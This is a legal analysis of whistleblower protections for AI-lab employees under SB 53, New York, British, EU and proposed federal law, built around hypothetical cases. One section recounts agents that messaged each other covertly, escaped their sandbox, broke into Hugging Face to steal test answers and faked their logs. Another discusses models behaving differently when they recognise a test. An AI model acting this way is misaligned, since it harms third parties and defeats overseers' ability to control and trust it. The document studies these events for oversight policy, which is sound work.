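
### Examples A to D compared

The table covers only subject matter. It assumes that the law covers the employee, who has good evidence, tells a permitted recipient and reveals no more than necessary. It also assumes that the company is a large frontier developer under SB 53 and sells models in the EU. A plain "yes" or "no" means that a statute's wording or a leading case settles the question. "Probably", "unclear" and "doubtful" mark answers that no court has tested.

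| Regime | A: dangerous test result | B: unreported incident | C: skipped tests | D: feared loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iniquity rule (Australia) | Doubtful: silence may not be a misdeed | Probably, if the breach is serious enough | Unclear: a lie might count, carelessness probably not | No: nobody has done wrong |
| English public-interest defence | Probably: it does not require wrongdoing | Probably: the breach continues | Probably: close to the breath-testing case | Unclear: future dangers can count, but this one is disputed |
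| California section 1102.5 | No: no breach of law | Yes: missed legal deadline | Yes: SB 53 makes the framework binding | No: no breach of law |
| California section 1107.1 | Probably, if an attack could harm more than 50 people | Yes: breach of SB 53 | Yes: breach of SB 53 | Doubtful: the danger must be "specific" |
| New York section 740 | Probably: danger to public health | Yes, once New York's own deadline applies in January 2027 | Probably, as a danger or a breach | Doubtful: the danger must be "specific" |
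| British statute | Probably, if harm is likely | Yes: foreign legal duties count | Yes: foreign legal duties count | Unclear: harm must be likely |
| EU Directive | Doubtful: the model is not on the market | Probably: breach of the AI Act | Probably: breach of the AI Act | No: no rule broken |
| Federal AI bill (not law) | Probably, if the company responded badly | Unclear: breaches of state law do not count | Unclear: breaches of state law do not count | Doubtful: the danger must be "specific" |

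The federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would protect employees in B and C less well than its reputation suggests. Missing a deadline under SB 53 doesn't breach federal law, so the engineer in B would have to show that the company had also responded badly to a substantial and specific danger. Californian employees could still rely on their state statutes, unless Congress overrode them.

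### How a safety failure becomes a breach of law

Breaking a promise to run safety tests is not usually illegal in itself, but the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The employee in example C can therefore point to the paragraph the company did not follow, and nobody has to decide how dangerous the release was.

The weakness of this approach is that the company writes the promises. While reviewing the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) observed that the bill set no particular standards for these plans and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers may also weaken a framework later, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. If the company in C had dropped the tests from its framework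 the week before the release, the employee would have had no breach to report, and the public might have learned of the change only after the model was on sale.

Before SB 53 passed, a draft of California's policy report seemed to suggest protecting employees who report lawful dangers only if the company had violated its own policies. Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold (2025) objected in *Whistleblower Protections Comments* that this would similarly give companies a reason not to adopt strong policies. The problem is milder under SB 53, because the law requires every large developer to have a framework and lists the subjects it must address. Companies may be retreating from strong policies anyway. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened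 or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points.

A company can also turn a lawful danger into a breach of law by making false statements about it. SB 53 bans frontier developers, large and small, from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. If the company in example A assured customers that its model could not help anyone make a weapon, the researcher would have a breach of law to report as well as a danger. The ban covers only statements, so saying nothing is legally safer for the company.

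The duty to report incidents helps the engineer in B, but it is narrower than one might expect. A developer must tell the state about stolen model weights only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. If thieves have copied the weights but not yet hurt anyone, the company may lawfully keep quiet. The same condition applies to losing control of a model. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* traces this condition to late amendments.

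These duties usually don't help the researcher in D, because a company doesn't break the law by disagreeing with a prediction. But if, for example, the company's own assessment found a serious chance that the next model would escape, and its regular summary to the state left that out, the researcher could report the omission under section 1102.5. A summary that honestly reports the majority view among the company's scientists is probably lawful, even if the researcher turns out to be right.

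Enforcement depends heavily on employees. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks, so enforcement relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was still unclear whether anyone was complying. California has since passed laws on independent verification of AI, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Outside auditors could eventually catch some skipped tests without a tip from staff.

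### The arithmetic of catastrophic risk

An employee who wants to report a danger that breaks no law has to rely on section 1107.1, whose protection depends on SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In July 2025, the bill had set it at more than 100 deaths.

Taken literally, the definition excludes a risk of 49 deaths, as LawAI complained, and also a risk of 50. But it counts serious injuries too, so 49 deaths and two serious injuries would meet the threshold of 51 people. An attack that killed 49 people would very likely seriously injure at least two more, so the difference between 49 deaths and 51 may matter less in practice than it seems to.

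The definition also does not refer to expected deaths, the number of deaths multiplied by their probability. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of enabling a single biological attack that kills 4,900 people, which makes 49 expected deaths. Another model often evades its users' control and is expected to cause 51 fatal accidents, each killing one person. The first model could qualify if a court considers 1% a "material" risk. The second has more expected deaths but could not qualify, because none of its accidents harms more than 50 people.

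Financial harm raises the same difficulty. If a model working unsupervised stole $100,000 from each of 20,000 people, the losses would total $2 billion, but a court would find a catastrophic risk only if it treated the thefts as one incident. The employee also cannot add different kinds of harm together. An incident that seriously injured 40 people and did $900 million in damage would reach neither threshold.

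Whether an attack qualifies depends on its cause as well as the amount of damage. If a criminal directed a model throughout a cyberattack, the attack would not qualify even if it did $5 billion in damage. A harder case is one where someone picks a target and leaves several hundred agents to carry out the attack. A court might decide that picking a target is not meaningful supervision. An employee predicting misuse can hardly know how closely the criminals will supervise their agents.

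This condition does not apply to weapons. A model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon can qualify even if a person plans the whole attack, which helps the researcher in A. The definition still leaves out some very large harms. A report that a medical chatbot's bad advice could seriously injure 300 patients in one day, without any crime, weapon or loss of control, would not fall under this part of section 1107.1.

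### What an OpenAI employee could have reported

Sayidali and colleagues thought it unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's account of the attack allows a more specific answer.

OpenAI had about two months of warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training had found a way to leave messages for one another by mid-May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet through a flaw in an internal software service. A team inside the company noticed some of this at the time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control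 of the service, and they took it offline. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

If an engineer had connected these events on 6 July and predicted that agents would soon attack another company, the engineer would still have needed a breach of law to report under section 1102.5. If OpenAI had broken a promise about security in its safety framework, that might have qualified. Computer crime was a weaker basis, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional access without permission, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended any. Hugging Face's chief executive saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies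 say*. An expert at the Future of Life Institute did tell KQED that the same attack by a foreign state would probably violate the act.

Section 1107.1 fits the cause of the incident well, since the agents evaded OpenAI's control and carried out a cyberattack without supervision, but the size of the harm is a problem. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories, but they injured nobody and did nothing close to $1 billion in damage. The engineer would have had to argue that agents with these abilities might do far more harm the next time they escaped. That argument is reasonable, but a court might not find the danger specific.

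New York has no such threshold, but section 740 requires a danger to public health or safety, and stealing test answers threatens neither. An engineer who feared that the agents might reach a hospital's network would have had a better case. The British statute raises the same difficulty. The engineer could try to report a likely criminal offence instead, but an AI agent is not a person and cannot commit one. The EU's AI Act might not have helped either, because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. An English judge weighing the public interest could have excused a confidential warning without finding any breach of law.

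The federal bill would have fit best of the statutes, since it also covers dangers to national security. But OpenAI had responded to the events of early July by removing the credential that the agents had shared, blocking the vulnerable parts of the service and telling the software's maker about the flaw. The engineer would have had to show, before the attack, that this response was not appropriate. AIWI and CARMA want Congress to remove this requirement.

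An employee who spoke up after the attack would have faced a different problem, because the incident apparently did not have to be reported. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The office seems to have been right, but this was not obvious in July. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) found that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm of a kind that had not occurred. The fourth is deception of the developer, and they thought its requirement of a materially higher catastrophic risk would be the hardest to satisfy.

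SB 53 excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing hacking skill, not honesty, so KQED read the exclusion too broadly when it said the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. The research group METR later found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes it easier to argue that they were deceptive.

An employee who reported in late July that OpenAI had to notify the state could therefore have been wrong about the law and still have had reasonable cause. After the August hearing, it would be harder to argue that an employee who made the same claim about a similar incident had reasonable cause. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words as California, so their new laws have the same gap. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is investigating the attack and might still find that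 OpenAI breached some other duty.

### Whether to close the gap

People who would keep the gap argue first that danger is hard to define. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework for tying its whistleblower provisions to "severe risk" without defining the term. The institute added that researchers have no agreed way to measure dangers such as loss of control. It also noted that four years after a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report. When the limits of a right are unclear, a company cannot easily train its managers to respect it, and employees may misjudge what it covers.

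Another worry is that reports of danger would turn into arguments about policy. By September 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development. If each of them had reported to the Attorney General that fast development endangers the public, the office would have received more than 1,000 reports making the same political argument. Legislators have already considered some of these questions. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill, after eight members of Congress from California wrote to him calling its concerns "hypothetical". On this view, an employee who loses such an argument should campaign for a new law and not expect special protection for repeating the argument to an official.

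A statute that met these objections would contain a closed list of dangers, with numbers where possible, which the legislature would extend as it learned more. Newsom's office says SB 53 was designed to be updated. But the annual review that the statute requires from January 2027 covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, so nobody has to reconsider what counts as a catastrophic risk.

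Supporters of closing the gap reply that legislators cannot update the list without information only the companies have. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes a dilemma in which acting early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave people exposed. More evidence would help with both problems, and employees are one source of it. The Hugging Face attack strengthens this argument because the warnings existed inside the company for weeks, and the law did not require anyone to pass them on.

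Bullock and Arnold recommend the "substantial and specific danger" test that already applies to federal employees. They also cite a Colorado bill that would have protected reports of a substantial risk "even if the developer is not out of compliance with any law". Neither wording requires a number of deaths or a particular kind of attack. Requiring a specific danger would also exclude most of the thousand policy complaints, since a general objection to the pace of development does not identify one. Congress already denies federal employees protection for simply disagreeing with a lawful policy decision, unless they reasonably believe it reveals such a danger or some other serious wrong.

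Arnold and Llerena would instead widen the companies' duties, requiring developers to report unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and security failures, even if no one has been harmed. An agency could adjust the details. Hiding such an event would then break the law, and any employee in California could report it under section 1102.5 without judging how dangerous the event was. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Wider reporting duties would suit people who dislike vague standards, but they would still miss any danger that neither the legislature nor the agency thought to list.

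The case for closing the gap seems stronger, at least for confidential reports to officials. An unnecessary report wastes some of an official's time and may leave the company defending a lawsuit from someone it had good reason to dismiss, but these harms are small compared with a preventable attack. Better evidence on the supposed flood of complaints should be available soon, because from January 2027 California's Attorney General must publish an annual summary of the reports employees make under section 1107.1.

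Broader wording would still do little to help the researcher in D, whose fear about the next model is substantial but not yet specific. The researcher would be in a stronger position with a record like OpenAI's from May and June, showing when and how earlier models got out and which weakness the company had left unfixed.

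## How much proof the employee needs

An employee who reports a danger can rarely prove that it is real. The whistleblower statutes in the United States, Britain and the EU don't require proof, but they do require good grounds for the belief. Under some of them, the likelihood of the harm also matters. That is a separate question, because a researcher might have excellent grounds for thinking that a model has only a 2% chance of causing a disaster. If the company applies for an injunction before trial, a judge has to decide how strong its case looks on untested evidence.

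### Reasonable mistakes

California's sections 1102.5 and 1107.1 both protect an employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" what they report. LawAI says people generally consider this standard friendly to whistleblowers. In the aircraft-parts case, the state's Supreme Court said an employee could rely on "reasonably based suspicions" and did not have to prove that the company had broken the law.

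The engineer in example B needs some of that leeway, because engineers usually can't see what their company has sent to the state. LawAI points out that this gives companies a reason to tell staff when they have reported an urgent incident. Otherwise an employee may go to the Attorney General about an incident the company has already reported.

The British statute requires a "reasonable belief", and the leading case is the Court of Appeal's *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007). Babula, an American lecturer, heard from students that his predecessor had divided the class into Muslims and non-Muslims, taught religion instead of the course, and wished for an attack like 11 September in London. In May 2004 Babula told the CIA and the FBI, and let the college know he had done so. The tribunal threw out his later whistleblowing claim because the crime he had in mind was stirring up racial hatred,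 whereas the remarks concerned religion. Stirring up religious hatred was not yet a crime.

The Court of Appeal revived the claim. According to the case summary *Babula v Waltham Forest College*, the court held that what matters is the particular worker's own belief, but that whether it is reasonable is "an objective test". A mistaken belief can pass that test. The head of a whistleblowing charity told the Law Gazette that the earlier rule, taken seriously, had required employees to get legal advice before they spoke.

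SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is hard to follow. A London engineer who read it carefully but misunderstood it would probably still be protected by the British statute. That protection is valuable to anyone trying to apply SB 53.

The employee must still hold the belief and may have to prove that they held it. Thompsons Solicitors describe the case of Mrs Capeling, who reported that six of ten contracts connected with medical devices were missing. She argued on appeal that this showed a breach of the regulations. The appeal failed, partly because she had produced no evidence that she had genuinely believed there was a breach. An AI lab employee who sends a manager a worrying chart without saying why it is worrying could have the same trouble proving their belief two years later.

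### What an expert should check first

Whether a belief is reasonable depends on who the employee is. The Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Korashi v Abertawe Bro Morgannwg University Local Health Board* (2011) gives the example of a healthy young man who dies during surgery for a sports injury. A layperson could reasonably suspect that somebody had blundered. An experienced surgeon knows the risks of the operation, so their opinion deserves respect, but the tribunal would expect them to read the records before accusing anyone.

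Korashi was himself an experienced obstetrician and gynaecologist in Wales. In 2006 he told the police that a colleague's gross negligence had led to four deaths. The colleague had not operated on three of the patients, and a professor who investigated thought Korashi had made the allegation without knowing what was in the hospital's records. The tribunal found Korashi's belief unreasonable. It also found that he had acted in bad faith, which at that time was enough to defeat his claim.

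In example A, a marketing employee who sees a slide saying that a model failed its biology test can probably rely on the slide without checking it. The researcher who ran the test can't, because a tribunal would expect the researcher to know how many times the model failed and whether the test was any good.

The closest case to a misreported AI evaluation is the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Dr Therese Mary William v Lewisham and Greenwich NHS Trust* (2024). Dr William, a consultant who treated newborn babies, had supervised an audit of a serious bowel disease in her department. She emailed a senior manager that the audit had found a rate above the national average, but the audit had compared the department's 10% with a range of 2% to 7% across high-income countries. She also blamed a colleague for a "few deaths", but the evidence mentioned only one and did not show that the colleague had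 caused it.

The first tribunal ruled against her. It said it respected her expertise, but that she could not have misunderstood someone else's study because she had run the audit herself. It thought she had exaggerated because she was angry with her colleague. The appeal judge accepted that the finding about the rates might have been harsh on its own, but he upheld the decision as a whole. A researcher makes much the same mistake by writing that a model "outperforms expert virologists" when the test compared it with graduate students.

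European human-rights law also expects employees to check their evidence. In September 2014 Lothar Gawlik, the deputy chief physician in a department of Liechtenstein's only public hospital, searched its electronic files and found four patients who had died after receiving morphine. He concluded that his superior was killing patients and went to the public prosecutor without opening the paper files, although he knew the electronic ones were incomplete. Two outside experts read the paper files and found that the treatment had been justified. The hospital dismissed Gawlik without notice.

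In *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Gawlik had acted without improper motives, that the public had a strong interest in such an allegation, and that disclosures can deserve protection even if they turn out to be wrong. He lost because an employee must verify the information "to the extent permitted by the circumstances", and reading the paper files would not have taken him long.

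*Abgelehnt*, a statement by the German campaign group Whistleblower-Netzwerk, calls this duty to investigate unreasonable. The objection has some force. Someone who believes that a superior is killing patients may not want to spend another day on research, and asking for files can alert the superior. At an AI company, searching through another team's logs might itself be grounds for dismissal. But the court required only the checks that Gawlik could easily have made. An engineer should read the files they already have access to and note which ones they could not see, without breaking into anything.

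English judges ask for something similar when an employee relies on the public-interest defence instead of the statute. In the *Spycatcher* case, Lord Goff said that a mere allegation of wrongdoing does not justify disclosure. The person who wants to disclose must first investigate as far as they reasonably can, and must then have "a credible allegation from an apparently reliable source". An AI researcher with direct access to the test results is usually a reliable source, but an engineer repeating something heard in conversation may not be.

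The British statute has a stricter test for some disclosures outside the company. A worker who goes to a regulator or a newspaper must normally have a reasonable belief that the information and any allegations in it are "substantially true". In *Korashi* the appeal tribunal thought that this applied to every allegation, so it would not be enough to believe the complaint was broadly true. Employees therefore have good reason to report only the allegations they can support and leave out those they merely suspect.

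### How likely the harm must be

*Kraus v Penna* (2004) is the main case on the British rule that a future harm must be "likely". According to the Law Gazette's *Public interest disclosures*, Kraus, a human-resources consultant, warned a client that its planned redundancies could breach employment law. The client soon ended his work. He lost his whistleblowing claim because the appeal tribunal read "likely" as "more probable than not", and he had believed only that a breach was possible.

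*Babula* overruled the part of *Kraus* that required the worker to be right about the law. It does not seem to have disturbed the reading of "likely" in *Kraus*, which tribunals still quote. A higher court could read the word differently. In a 2009 disability discrimination case, the House of Lords decided that "likely" meant only that something "could well happen". A whistleblower's lawyer could argue that the word should mean the same in a statute meant to encourage early warnings.

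American federal employees face a different test, "substantial and specific danger." New York uses the same phrase, and SB 53 uses "specific and substantial danger." The leading decisions concern Teresa Chambers, then chief of the United States Park Police. In late 2003 she told the *Washington Post* that her force had too little money and too few officers. The government suspended her within days of the article and dismissed her the following July.

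The board that hears such cases rejected her whistleblowing claim because it saw only a disagreement about policy. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008) sent the case back, because a policy disagreement can also reveal a danger. The court said that the board should consider:

- how likely the harm is;
- how soon it may happen;
- how bad it would be.

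The likelihood and timing of the harm help determine whether the danger is specific, and its severity helps determine whether the danger is substantial. An employee is not protected for disclosing a danger that could cause harm only "under speculative or improbable conditions".

In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the same court applied these factors. Chambers had said that accidents were increasing on a parkway where two officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four. The court held that this statement was protected because she had identified the place, the cause and a harm that had already begun. Her remark that she had asked for $8 million more was not protected. She got her job back in January 2011, according to Federal News Network's *The unusual case of the Park Police firing* (2011).

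In one of the earlier cases the court cited, a designer of body armour for soldiers complained that real mines were far more powerful than the ones the army had told him to design for. His complaint was protected even though no soldier had yet been hurt. An AI tester could similarly argue that a company had tested its safeguards only against unskilled attackers, when much more skilful ones exist.

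### A 2% chance of 10,000 deaths

Suppose the researcher in example A estimates a 50% chance that the company will release the model without better safeguards, a 20% chance that a capable group will then try to use it for a biological attack, and a 20% chance that such an attempt will succeed and kill 10,000 people. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a 2% chance of a successful attack, or 200 expected deaths.

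If the researcher reports in Britain that someone is likely to commit a crime, the report fails on the *Kraus* reading, because 2% is far below 50%. A report that a faulty robot has a 60% chance of killing one person would pass, although the expected deaths are only 0.6. This reading is therefore a poor way to decide which warnings matter.

The researcher would do better to rely on danger to health or safety, because the statute requires that someone is likely to be "endangered", not that someone is likely to die. Most people would agree that an airline endangers its passengers if it sells seats on a plane with a 2% chance of crashing. On that view, the researcher needs to show only that people will probably be exposed to the risk. The 50% chance of release falls just short of more probable than not, but an announced release date might solve that problem.

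The harm would be overwhelmingly severe under the *Chambers* factors, but the company would call a 2% chance improbable and say the harm depends on a chain of events that may never happen. The factors require a danger to be specific as well as substantial, rather than measuring expected deaths, so a very large number of deaths doesn't automatically make up for a vague account of how they would occur.

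The researcher's best answer comes from the 1978 Senate report that the court quoted in 2008. The report said that an engineer who reported an inadequate cooling system in a nuclear reactor would be protected, but someone who complained that an agency wasn't doing enough for the environment would not. An inadequate cooling system may never cause an accident, but it is a specific fault in a specific reactor, and the consequences could be terrible. If the researcher can name the model, the step in making a weapon that it helps with and the safeguard that fails, the 2% report should have a fair chance of protection. Courts in California and New York don't have to follow the federal decisions but may well find them useful.

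A judge applying the English public-interest defence would have more freedom. The Court of Appeal in the psychiatrist's case was satisfied with "a real risk" of danger, and a 2% chance of 10,000 deaths could reasonably count as one.

### What the company must show before trial

English judges used to grant employers an injunction before trial if the employer had an arguable case and the balance of convenience favoured keeping the secret until then. Section 12 of the Human Rights Act 1998 made these injunctions harder to get. A judge may not restrain publication before trial unless the applicant is "likely" to establish that publication should not be allowed.

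The House of Lords explained the word in *Cream Holdings v Banerjee* (2004). Chumki Banerjee had been financial controller at a company in the Cream nightclub group. After the company dismissed her, she gave copies of its documents to the *Liverpool Echo*, which published allegations of corruption involving a director and a council official. The group obtained an injunction against further disclosures. The Court of Appeal upheld it by two votes to one, but the Lords lifted it.

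Lord Nicholls said that the applicant must normally show that it is more likely than not to win at trial. A lower probability may be enough if disclosure would have particularly grave consequences, or if the judge needs a short order to keep things as they are while considering the application.

The exception for grave consequences could work against AI employees. In example A, the company would argue that publishing the test result might help someone make a weapon, so the judge should silence the researcher even if the company's case is a little weak. This argument gets stronger as the model gets more dangerous. It is much weaker against a confidential report to a regulator, or against a statement in example C that the company skipped some tests.

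In the United States, the company normally has to show that it is likely to win and that it would suffer irreparable harm without the order. The judge also considers the hardship to each side and the public interest. In both countries, there is seldom time for much cross-examination at this stage, so documents from before the dispute matter a lot.

A dismissed British employee who asks the tribunal to keep the contract running must also show that the claim is "likely" to succeed. The Employment Tribunal's *Mr Ashley South v World of Books Grove Limited* explains that "likely" here means "a pretty good chance of success". The Employment Tribunal's *Mrs G Wilson v Diageo Scotland Limited* calls this use of the word a "possibly unhelpful" term of art, because it does not mean better than 50%, and in practice judges treat it as more demanding than that. The word "likely" could therefore come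 up three times in a London researcher's dispute, with a different meaning each time.

### Test results as evidence

AI evaluations are often small. Suppose a model gives usable advice on making a weapon in 3 of 20 independent runs. The usual statistical method shows that the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. The researcher has good grounds for saying that the model can give such advice, since one well-checked success proves it, but little basis for saying how often it does.

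A company that ran the test 20 times without seeing the advice also lacks strong evidence that the model won't give it. A model that gives the advice 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of not giving it in 20 runs. A negative test result therefore doesn't by itself make an employee's belief unreasonable.

Companies also run many tests, and some will raise false alarms. If each of ten independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will occur. An employee who reports the one bad result and leaves out nine good ones is open to the criticism that defeated Dr William. Repeating the bad test helps, because a false alarm caused by chance is unlikely to recur. But a faulty test may give the same wrong result every time.

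Colleagues will often disagree about what a result means. That should not defeat the employee's case, since the doctors in the psychiatrist's case disagreed too, and in *Chambers* the court asked only whether a disinterested observer could reasonably reach the employee's conclusion. The observer is assumed to know the facts "known to and readily ascertainable by the employee", which would include a colleague's written objections. Researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control, so the company can't easily say that the researcher in example D ignored an accepted method, but the researcher can't cite one in support either.

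Test results are also harder to interpret when models recognise that they are being tested, as Coxon said they often do. Suppose a model is run 100 times. In 60 runs its output mentions that it may be in a test, and it misbehaves in only one of them. It misbehaves in eight of the other 40. The misbehaviour rate is 9% overall, but 20% in the runs where the model doesn't mention a test. An employee who knows both figures has reasonable grounds to think the company's 9% understates the danger. The company could answer that the model was playing along with an artificial scenario, or had recognised more of the tests than it mentioned. More realistic tests might settle the argument, if the employee can get permission to run them.

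Logs also need careful checking because agents can fake them, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident. An engineer who relies on an agent's account of what it did when network records are available is in much the same position as Gawlik, who relied on electronic files.

A researcher who may have to defend a belief in court would want a record of:

- the version of the model, the prompts and the settings;
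- every run, including those in which nothing happened;
- who graded the answers, and what the model's score was compared with;
- any objections from colleagues, and the researcher's replies;
- each step from the test result to the harm, with a rough probability and the reasons for it;
- the relevant files that the researcher could not open.

The best time to write this down is the day of the test. A company can dismiss as an excuse a statement that the researcher drafted after losing the job, but a dated note in the company's own system is harder to dismiss.

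## Who may be told

Whether the law protects an employee who reveals good evidence of a danger can depend on who receives it. A statute may protect a researcher in San Francisco who sends a bad test result to the California Attorney General, but probably not a colleague who sends the same result to a charity that studies AI safety, even if the charity would understand it better.

### Six recipients compared

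The table assumes that the law covers the employee and the subject, that the employee has good evidence, and that the disclosure is no broader than necessary. "Not listed" means the statute does not name the recipient, though another law may protect the conversation.

| Regime | Manager | Regulator or attorney general | Legislator | Employee's own lawyer | Outside safety organisation | Press or public |
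|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English public-interest defence | Yes | Yes, if it can act | Unclear | Doubtful since *Saab* | Doubtful | Rarely |
| Iniquity rule (Australia) | Yes | Yes, if it can redress the wrong | Doubtful | Unclear | Doubtful | Almost never |
| Australian Corporations Act | Senior managers | Corporate and financial regulators | Only after telling a regulator | Yes, for advice on the Act | No | Journalists, only after telling a regulator |
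| American contract law | Yes | Usually | Probably | Probably | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| California section 1102.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in testimony to an inquiry; otherwise unclear | Not listed | No | No |
| California section 1107.1 | Yes | Attorney General or a federal authority | Unclear for Congress | Not listed | No | No |
| New York section 740 | Yes | Yes, usually after telling the employer | Yes, usually after telling the employer | Not listed | No | No |
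| British statute | Yes | Yes, if prescribed for the subject | MPs, on prescribed subjects | Yes | On extra conditions | On extra conditions |
| EU Directive | Yes | Yes | Probably counts as going public | Not listed | Probably counts as going public | Under Article 15 |
| Federal AI bill (not law) | Yes | Yes | Yes, members of Congress | Not listed | No | No |

Telling a manager is rarely a breach of confidence, because the information belongs to the company. But a lab that restricts a file to a few people might object if an engineer forwards it to a manager outside that group.

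The law protects telling a lawyer less reliably than most people would expect. Section 43D of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* protects a British worker who makes a qualifying disclosure "in the course of obtaining legal advice", and the worker need not believe that every allegation is substantially true. Most of the American statutes do not mention private lawyers. The federal trade-secret immunity covers disclosures to them, but only about suspected breaches of law, so it would not help the researcher in example A.

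Australia's Corporations Act softens the strict iniquity rule considerably. Since 2019 it has protected company staff who report misconduct, including conduct that endangers the public, and has given them immunity from claims for breach of contract. An employee who has told a regulator can tell a journalist or a member of parliament after 90 days if nobody seems to be acting, or sooner if people's health or safety is in substantial and imminent danger. Before doing so, the employee must give the regulator written notice. The two main regulators that can receive these reports supervise companies and banks, and neither has much experience testing AI models.

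### Why judges prefer a recipient who can act

In *Francome v Mirror Group Newspapers Ltd* (1984), the *Daily Mirror* had acquired illegal recordings of the champion jockey John Francome's telephone calls, which it said implicated him in wrongdoing. The Court of Appeal stopped the newspaper from publishing them before trial. Sir John Donaldson called the media's work in exposing crime and hypocrisy invaluable, but thought journalists "peculiarly vulnerable" to confusing the public interest with their own. He thought that giving the tapes to the police or to the Jockey Club, which then governed racing, would serve the public as well as publishing them.

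Scott J applied similar reasoning to an employee in *Re a Company's Application* (1989). A former compliance officer at a financial firm was threatening to report it to its regulator and to the tax authorities. The firm accused him of acting out of malice. Scott J allowed him to report to each body on the matters it dealt with, but kept an injunction that barred him from telling anyone else. The judge declined to examine the allegations himself. He reasoned that if they were invented, the officials could decide not to pursue them and the firm would suffer little harm.

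Under that reasoning, an employee with imperfect evidence has good reason to choose a regulator over a newspaper. The employee cannot count on the same leniency at a full trial, because *Saab* required a reasonable belief even for a report to an investigator. Given Scott's division of the subject matter, an AI employee would also find it hard to justify telling a privacy regulator with no power over weapons that a model can help make a biological weapon.

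The recipient does not have to be an official. In the American case about the oil well, Sperry-Sun's employees told the neighbours whose oil and gas the well was producing, and the neighbours could sue. If an AI agent had entered a hospital's network, the hospital would have a similar interest in hearing about it. An organisation that studies AI risks has suffered no loss and usually has no power to stop a release, so its claim to the information is weaker.

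Judges have been more willing to accept disclosure to the press when the responsible body was itself part of the problem. In the breath-testing case, the Home Office was defending the machine. In *Jockey Club v Buffham* (2002), the club's former head of security had kept documents about its investigations and passed them to journalists. According to Press Gazette, the club obtained an injunction against him and served it on the BBC. 5RB's *Jockey Club v Buffham* explains that Mr Justice Gray let the BBC use the documents in a programme because the public interest outweighed the club's right of confidence. The Jockey Club itself regulated the sport, so the BBC would have achieved little by taking the evidence to the regulator.

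The former head of security remained bound by the injunction after the ruling. Likewise, a court could still forbid an AI lab employee to discuss an internal report that a newspaper has printed.

### The British steps

The British statute turns this preference into a series of steps, with more conditions as the employee moves further from the company:

- **The employer (section 43C).** The worker needs only the reasonable beliefs that every qualifying disclosure requires. If somebody else is responsible for the problem, the worker may tell them instead, so an agency tester can report a fault to the lab.
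- **A legal adviser (section 43D).** The disclosure must be part of getting legal advice.
- **A minister (section 43E).** This is for people who work for certain public bodies, so it does not help staff at a private lab.
- **A prescribed person (section 43F).** This is normally a regulator on the government's list. The worker must reasonably believe that the subject is one the government has assigned to that regulator, and that the information and any allegation are substantially true.
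- **Anyone else (section 43G).** The worker must also not be acting for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. In addition, the worker must have already told the employer or a prescribed person, or expect retaliation for telling them, or expect the employer to destroy or hide evidence when no prescribed person exists.
- **Anyone else, for an exceptionally serious failure (section 43H).** The worker need not have told anyone first or fear retaliation. The requirements about truth, personal gain and reasonableness still apply.

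To decide whether a disclosure under section 43G was reasonable, a tribunal considers who received it, how serious the problem is, whether the problem is continuing, and what the employer or regulator did about any earlier report. An engineer who told a manager about skipped tests in March, heard nothing and wrote to a newspaper in June would have a decent case, unless they sold the story.

Example A could well be exceptionally serious under section 43H if people are likely to gain access to the model. A tribunal would then look closely at whom the employee told. Telling a biosecurity specialist who is used to handling dangerous information might be reasonable even if telling a newspaper would not be, because the specialist can assess the result without spreading it.

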